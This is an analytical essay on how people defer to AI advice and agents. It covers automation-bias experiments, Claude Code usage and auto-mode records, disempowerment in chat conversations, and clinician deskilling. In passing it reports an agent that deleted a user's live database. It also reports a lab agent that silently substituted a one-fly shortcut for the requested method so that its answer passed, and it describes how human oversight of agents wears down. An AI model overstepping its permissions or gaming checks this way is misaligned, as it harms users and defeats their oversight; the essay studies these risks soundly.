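In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people use a chatbot they can ignore. Across three experiments and a small additional sample, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

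Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and the following rates cover only those puzzles.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct without the chatbot |
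|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (359 people) | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Study 2 (485 people), no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Study 3 (450 people), no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

The 79.8% in Study 1 exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because more than half of the answers people gave without it were also wrong. Comparing accuracy is more informative. People who could consult the chatbot answered 71.0% of the puzzles correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a difference of 39.5 percentage points, although they consulted it on only about 54% of the puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when they did not consult it, it had a great deal of effective authority when they did, because its output determined whether they got the puzzle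 right in about 74% of those cases.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person accepts an AI's answer without critical evaluation. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which a person uses a tool strategically while still reasoning. But they infer which one happened from the final answer, counting it as surrender if someone followed wrong advice and as offloading if someone rejected it and answered correctly. A participant who thought carefully and found the chatbot's explanation convincing would still count as having surrendered. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers than that people stopped thinking.

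In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed right advice slightly more often. This suggests that they became more selective rather than more suspicious of the chatbot in general. Still, when the chatbot was wrong, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% without it. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the study cannot show how much each contributed. People also rarely get such immediate feedback on a chatbot's mistakes in ordinary use.

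A 30-second limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but it did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's combined experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answer and find the right one. Time pressure may leave people just as willing to reject the chatbot's answer but less able to improve on it.

### Why the rates vary so much

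In some experiments, people rarely follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI system, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

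*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts judge whether the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples was above a threshold, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they gave up a correct judgment because of wrong advice. In 29 others, they corrected a mistake because of the AI's estimate. Time pressure did not change how often they were misled, but it made their estimates less accurate when they were.

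The 7% and 9% figures are not directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%. Shaw and Nave counted everyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it. The other two studies counted only people who changed their minds, so they left out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The 560 assessments also included many in which the AI was right. People may also be less willing to change an answer once they have given it. If so, asking for a person's judgment before showing the machine's would reduce deference, but neither experiment compared the two orders.

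People may also defer more when they have little at stake or don't know the subject. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting automation bias had used paid online workers or unfamiliar tasks. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

But experts can defer a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and 19.8% when they were wrong.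 For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled many experts on a familiar kind of task. However, no patient depended on their ratings, and real products may be wrong less often.

Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors reduced accuracy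 on those cases by about 29 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

Evidence from real consultations is less alarming but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference. Physicians are therefore unlikely to have copied the chatbot's output wholesale. But the trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show how they would have responded to bad advice.

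People who follow a machine's hiring recommendations can adopt its criteria as well as its facts. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among job applicants with recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without recommendations but followed severely biased ones about 90% of the time. They still made the final choice, but the software largely determined whom they chose. The applicants were invented, however, so participants did not have to work with the people they selected.

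### Effort and the AI label

Some experiments change one feature of the task at a time, which helps to show why people leave errors alone. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers made corrections take extra effort for some people, chosen at random, and showed that this caused them to accept more mistakes. The best predictor of how many errors people found was their attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured beforehand in some participants. Since attitudes could not be assigned at random, people who like AI may miss more errors for some other reason.

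Attributing a mark to AI can also affect how well people correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, attributed either to an AI or to another teacher. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports a sample of more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' corrections left 22% more unfairness if the mark was attributed to AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the original mark was too generous, the attribution made no significant difference. Whether people trust AI more than other people can therefore depend on the kind of error.

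### Feeling in control

People who follow a machine may still feel that the decision is theirs. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency. People asked about it directly may give the answer they think they should, so many researchers measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency for a voluntary action and its effect to seem closer together in time than they are.

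In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues asked people to press a key, which produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and to report the times of both from a fast-moving clock hand. Compared with trials in which each event occurred alone, people judged the key press to be about 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval between them seemed about 61 milliseconds shorter. When the researchers used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make the finger move, the interval seemed longer.

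Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues applied this measure to automation in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other traffic at four levels of automation. At the lowest level, they chose the manoeuvre and carried it out themselves, and at the highest, the computer did both. They then estimated the time between the command and a signal that the manoeuvre had worked. The more the computer did, the longer the interval seemed and the less control people said they had, so in this experiment their sense of control matched the real division of work.

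People's sense of agency can also change while the division of work stays the same. Le Goff and colleagues used a similar aircraft task in 2018 and found that people accepted the automation more readily and performed better when messages told them what it was about to do. Such messages give people a chance to step in, but these findings don't show that people would do so if the automation's plan were wrong.

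Other research casts doubt on what intentional binding measures. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that the interval between a button press and its result also seemed shorter when a machine pressed the button, and argued that believing one event caused the other was enough. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush and colleagues used virtual reality to compare matching scenes with and without the participant's own action, and found an equally strong effect in both. A short perceived interval may therefore show only that people recognised cause and effect. This makes a longer interval under automation weak evidence by itself that people felt less in control.

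In two experiments described earlier, people's feeling of control did not always match their actual control. Students in Wen and colleagues' experiment sometimes felt more control when a program was overriding them. Participants in Didion and colleagues' experiment showed no feeling of agency for outcomes that their own instructions had caused.

Confidence can be misleading in a similar way. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Confidence in an answer is different from a sense of agency, but a confident person has one less reason to check.

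### When following the machine is right

If an experimenter makes a third or half of the advice wrong, people who defer to it will often be wrong too. Much real advice is more accurate than that. Whether a person should defer depends on who is more likely to be right when the person and the machine disagree.

Suppose a person answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a program answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the program will be right on 19% of the questions and only the person on 4%, so they will disagree on 23%. Always following the program gives an accuracy of 95%. If the person overrules it in a random 30% of their disagreements, accuracy falls to 90.5%. If the person could always tell which of them was right, accuracy would rise to 99%. Keeping a person in charge therefore improves accuracy only if they choose well when to overrule the program.

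This arithmetic helps explain the main result of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. The combination also did worse at making decisions than at creating something. Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's.

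The same pattern appeared when physicians used a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had the model with others who used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Those who had the model therefore made little use of its advantage. They may have rejected good answers, or asked questions that led to worse ones. Either way, telling them to be more sceptical would probably not have helped.

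A more recent study by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, tested how well teams could judge whether social science results were reproducible. Teams did worse when AI led, and AI-assisted teams did no better than human-only teams. This ranking applies to the systems and tasks they tested, and a more capable AI could reverse it.

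As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the example in which the program is right 95% of the time, so deferring to it will more often be sensible and a person who overrides it at random will do more harm. But accuracy is the right standard only where people agree on what counts as a correct answer. In the hiring experiment, a program that perfectly predicted a biased employer's choices would still have given bad advice.

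### Causes that take minutes and causes that take months

Randomized experiments show that some conditions affect how often people follow or miss a machine's errors. People accept more errors when correcting them takes more work, and they accept more overly harsh marks when the marks are labelled "AI". They accept fewer errors when offered money combined with immediate feedback, or when taught about commission errors. The evidence for time pressure is weaker because it made people perform worse without reliably making them defer more. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more also followed wrong advice more often, but Shaw and Nave measured trust rather than changing it.

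Habituation within a session is likely, given the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. The claim that months of good results make people check less goes beyond this evidence. Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist ten correct suggestions first, so they had no comparison group in which they hadn't built up trust. None of these experiments repeatedly planted errors for the same people over months of normal work, which would be necessary to observe authority drift as it happened.

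*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. This fits Bainbridge's prediction that people lose skills they stop using. But the researchers did not randomly assign physicians to use AI, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. They also measured how physicians performed without AI, not how often physicians would have followed it when it was wrong.

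## Records of AI agents in everyday use

Experiments on deference usually last about an hour, but companies that sell AI agents have records of people using them for months. These records show which decisions people leave to an agent and how experienced users differ from new ones. Nobody planted errors in the users' work, though, so the records can't show how often people would have followed a wrong output.

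### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read the transcript of each session and listed the meaningful decisions. It classed each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run), then attributed it to the user or to Claude.

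On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

A typical session had about four prompts from the user, and each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Having more say over the plan didn't necessarily cause Claude to take more actions, since a vague request like "tidy up this project" can lead to both.

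A user can stay in control of an agent through a long run of actions. The same model rated how well each user knew the subject of the task. A prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. An accountant who tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce, and notices when Claude gets one wrong, can leave the programming to Claude and still control the result. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of their sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Being able to redirect an agent in practice seems to depend on knowing the subject. But the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the ratings already reflect who was directing the work.

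Anthropic could count prompts and actions directly, but it relied on a model to read the transcripts and estimate the decision shares, rate expertise and judge which sessions failed. The company checked some of these classifications against automatic records, such as whether any code had changed, but no automatic record shows whose idea a change was. If Claude proposes an approach and the user types "yes", the decision could reasonably be attributed to either. The transcripts also leave out what happened outside the session. A manager may have chosen the feature at a meeting, and a colleague may reject the finished code the next day.

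### When a choice of method changes the result

The classifier's counts give every decision the same weight. When Grigorev lost his database, he would have scored well on planning because he set the goal and ruled out touching the live platform, but the command that deleted the platform was an execution decision.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a subtler case from a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on ordinary scientific tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's normal method was to average each fly's speeds and then average the results across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the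 permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

The scientists had decided what to measure, but the agent chose the method. That choice changed what the result meant, though nobody could have known this from the output alone. One fly's speed cannot show how a group behaves or how much its members differ.

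The boundary between planning and execution also depends on how much the user writes down. The laboratory's team debated whether to give agents little more than the goal and the data or to spell out intermediate steps. A user's instruction to average each fly first counts as planning, but if the user leaves it out, the agent makes that decision while writing code, and a classifier could easily count it as execution. A user's share of the planning decisions can therefore be high partly because they never mentioned some of the important ones. The 70% in Anthropic's study is a share of the decisions that the classifier listed as planning, so users may have made less than 70% of the decisions that mattered to the result.

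Passi and Singh's case comes from a team that was looking for failures and already knew the right answer. The case shows that a choice about how to carry out a task can replace the user's question with a different one, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. A busy user who gets a plausible number from an agent has much less reason than that team to investigate how the agent produced it.

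### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares users of Claude Code with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

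One reading is that authority gradually shifts to the agent as people get used to it. They check fewer actions because earlier ones turned out well, so more of the agent's choices go unexamined. Anthropic prefers another reading, in which users switch to a better kind of supervision. New users approve each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

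The interruptions are some evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but only some interruptions are attempts to correct the agent. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users had received enough help to carry on alone. These percentages combine new and experienced users, so they don't show whether experience makes people better at catching mistakes. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

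The comparison may also exaggerate how much individual users change. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while more cautious people may have used the agent less or stopped using it. To distinguish this from a change in individual behavior, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time.

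Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is reasonable if there is less to correct, so a falling count is not by itself a sign of drift.

Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these cases, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches. The user then has a real decision to make, but only among options the agent has drawn up. If all the options share a flaw, choosing among them won't remove it, even though a classifier might attribute the choice to the user.

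People who build their own agents on Anthropic's models supervise complex work less than simple work. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because the model used to classify the records sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

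Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results too. Some independent figures come from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses activity records from companies whose programmers work with Claude Code. Jellyfish defines supervision as the percentage of a turn during which a person is actively involved, and calls it low at 30% or less. Supervision was low in 9% of turns among the shortest nine-tenths, and in 83% among the longest thousandth.

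This supports the view that people leave the longest jobs mostly to the agent, but part of the result follows from the definitions, since a turn ends when the person next does something. The records also detect typing rather than attention. Someone who watches the screen for an hour without touching the keyboard looks the same as someone who has gone to lunch. Jellyfish can't tell an interruption from a message that adds context, so its data don't settle which reading of Anthropic's figures is right. (Jellyfish sells software for measuring programmers' work, so it has commercial interests too, though different ones.)

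### How automatic checking became the default

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users accepted 97% of these prompts. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Habit probably explains part of the 97%, because most of the testers in an Anthropic experiment also approved a clearly dangerous command. Such high rates could otherwise be sensible if nearly all the commands are harmless.

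Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. Some of these rejections may only be requests for a small change, but users evidently read the plans and expect their answer to matter. They therefore seem to have much more effective authority over plans than over individual commands.

Many users had reduced the number of permission prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can issue commands itself. The share of users with rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode Grigorev had been using, which skips all permission prompts.

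On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some received a message asking whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on these plans. Other companies have made similar changes. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent gives final approval for some actions.

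For people who had been clicking through the prompts, the new default mostly formalized a shift that had already happened. They had the formal right to refuse each command but almost never used it, so the agent's choice nearly always stood. When people approved commands without reading them, this was authority drift. The 97% also includes people who read every command and agreed with it, and nobody knows how many did so.

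The allow-rules are a less clear case. A user who writes one has openly given permission, so the agent's greater freedom is not strictly drift. But a user who allows all Python programs to avoid a few tedious prompts may permit more than they intended, because a Python program can do almost anything.

In other respects, the August change did more than recognise existing habits. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow-rules, so the change added a check for some users who had had none. It also let a classifier, whose basic rules Anthropic writes, block commands. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secret data elsewhere, and anyone who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But careful users lost the chance to review each action unless they changed the setting back.

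Anthropic argues that the change makes work safer. Among sessions that its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The safety system may also flag different kinds of session in each mode. The gap is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm the new default prevented.

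### Personal decisions in ordinary conversations

A programmer can often test an agent's work by running it, but someone who uses AI to write to an estranged brother has no such test and may care whether the words are their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for signs that people were giving up too much agency in personal conversations like this. Their study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025.

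The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

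Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still produce 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

People came closest to transferring authority when they delegated actions that depended on their values. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent its text almost word for word, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because it counts only people who said so in the same conversation.

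These people usually handed authority to Claude themselves, by asking it to decide. In most conversations about delegated actions, users returned for help at each new step without handing over more as the conversation went on, although a substantial number did escalate. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone who first asked for help with wording was asking months later whether to end the relationship.

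Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not necessarily disempowering. A person who hates writing condolence letters may be glad to send one that Claude drafted, and may mean every word. Drift isn't necessarily disempowering either. The hospital purchasing manager's strong, well-matched program came to make most of her decisions, but she got more of what she wanted.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to which cases are harmful. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that people had acted or judged against their own values. People may not recognise disempowerment while it is happening, though they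 seem to dislike it once they do.

In the rated sample, moderate and severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the topics where it was already highest. The researchers could not say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

### Whether people lose the skill to disagree

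A person who can no longer do a task well will find it harder to notice when a machine does it badly. The Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that using AI can weaken a person's skills. After their centres introduced AI, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the comparison covers 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, and that the 95% confidence interval for the fall in adenoma detection runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that most of the doctors found fewer adenomas afterwards, and that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. This could mean that more skilled doctors lose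 more of their skill, but an unusually high rate over three months is also likely to drop back by chance.

Something other than AI, such as the season, may also explain part of the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

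| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group's results without AI changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors found fewer polyps at the end, five found more and two found about the same number.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their performance in others without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

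The trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp includes a fall from about 28% of examinations to 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

Learning with AI may have different effects from adopting it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI performed better later. Bainbridge worried about operators who had never worked by hand, but in this study the software may have taught beginners what to look for. With so few doctors, differences in talent or supervision could easily produce the same result.

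### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) bring together claims about fatigue, skill loss and approval ratings. They extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging a rapid stream of plans, commands and results. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about where US presidents were born.

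People who cannot read all this use shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also practise the underlying work less often and become less able to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could also affect training, because developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour those qualities over correctness, and users would then check the outputs even less.

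Authority could then shift towards the agent without any user or developer choosing this. Users would notice only that the tool had become more pleasant to work with, and developers would see rising approval.

The evidence varies from step to step. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which fits the claim about fatigue. The colonoscopy studies conflict on skill loss. For the last step, Sharma and colleagues found that people like some disempowering conversations, which shows how approval could mislead a developer. But they also tested a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which answers people will favour. Selecting answers with this model did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies to 360 artificial prompts designed to draw them out, so nobody has yet shown the whole loop operating.

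Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is still changing. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The rising interruption rate among experienced users gives the objection some support, if those users interrupt at the right times. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations would be enough, because people can accept an explanation as uncritically as a command.

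Proposals include having people record their own judgment before they see the agent's, rotating them between work with and without AI, and planting known errors to see whether they notice. Another is to measure how long people spend on each review. People might be paying less attention if review times fell while the approval rate stayed the same, or if review times stopped rising when the work became more complex.

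Repeating these checks on the same people over many months could reveal authority drift, but it would also be a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could use review times to judge staff, and staff who knew this could wait a minute before clicking "approve".

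## Arguments and rules about who should hold authority

If an employer finds that staff approve an agent's actions without reading them, it can try to improve the checking or let the agent decide without approval. The right choice depends partly on how well people and agents perform, and partly on who has the right to choose the goal and who answers for the result.

### The case for letting the machine decide

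If a person and a program have the same goal and the program makes fewer mistakes, the person will get better results on average by letting it decide. Some decisions, like those the pilots faced over Überlingen, leave people no time to think. Human checks can also achieve very little. Anthropic's testers, for example, stopped fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. A check like that takes time and may create false confidence. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they heard that a human was in the loop, and warns that such trust can harm them if the oversight doesn't work.

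Some US fighter aircraft already have a system that takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). This can happen when pilots lose track of which way is up, or faint because a tight turn drains blood from their brains.

Systems before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that a warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and that a conscious one may misread it or make the wrong manoeuvre. Auto-GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up sharply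 and then returns control to the pilot.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who fainted in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over three miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when Auto-GCAS pulled it up. His instructor, in another aircraft, could only call "recover" over the radio.

The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system ranked three principles: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, which makes sense because pilots can switch the system off and probably would if it kept taking control. To find out how late it should act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers called the time between that moment and the last possible escape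 the "nuisance budget". If the system acts within that time, pilots do not feel it has interfered too early, and the aircraft can still clear the ground.

In testing that ended in 2010, Auto-GCAS pulled the aircraft up 1,670 times without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots since 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13. Both organisations helped to develop it, but it is hard to see what else could have saved the pilot in a case like the student's. Their claim that it can prevent 98% of such crashes is less certain, because that figure refers to past accidents, in which pilots flew without the system. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to save them may fly more aggressively.

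Lockheed Martin says pilots can override the system. This protects them if the system is faulty, but it also lets a disoriented pilot overrule a system that is working correctly. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, records that an early test team let pilots override the system at all times because pilots insisted on final authority. It says testing and talks with other test pilots later "changed that attitude". Airliner manufacturers also disagree about whether pilots should always be able to override automation. Laux describes "hard automation", which can overrule the pilot, and "soft automation", which the pilot can always overrule.

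Auto-GCAS has authority over the aircraft, but only for a few seconds and for a purpose that every pilot shares. The air force granted this authority openly, so it is not authority drift. It also differs from the MCAS software on the 737 MAX, which Boeing had not told the pilots about.

### The case against

Being good at reaching a goal does not give a machine the right to choose the goal. A surgeon may know far better than a patient how to operate, but the patient decides whether to have the operation. Similarly, a program might accurately predict how long each person on a transplant list would live with a new organ, but that would not mean the organ should go to whoever would live longest rather than whoever has waited longest.

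People could choose the goals and let machines decide how to reach them. This works well for keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground, but the two kinds of decision can't always be separated. The coding agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group was only carrying out a task, but its choice changed the question the scientists had asked.

A more accurate machine can also make a whole system less reliable if everyone uses it. Suppose that doctors misread 5% of scans and a program misreads 2%. If two doctors read each scan and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.25% of scans. Two copies of the program make the same mistakes, so both will be wrong on 2%. The doctors will disagree on about 9.5% of scans, which is expensive, but each disagreement tells the hospital where to look again. The copies never disagree, so their errors stay hidden. (Two doctors can share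 a blind spot too, as the crew of the Palau did when everyone left out the deviation.)

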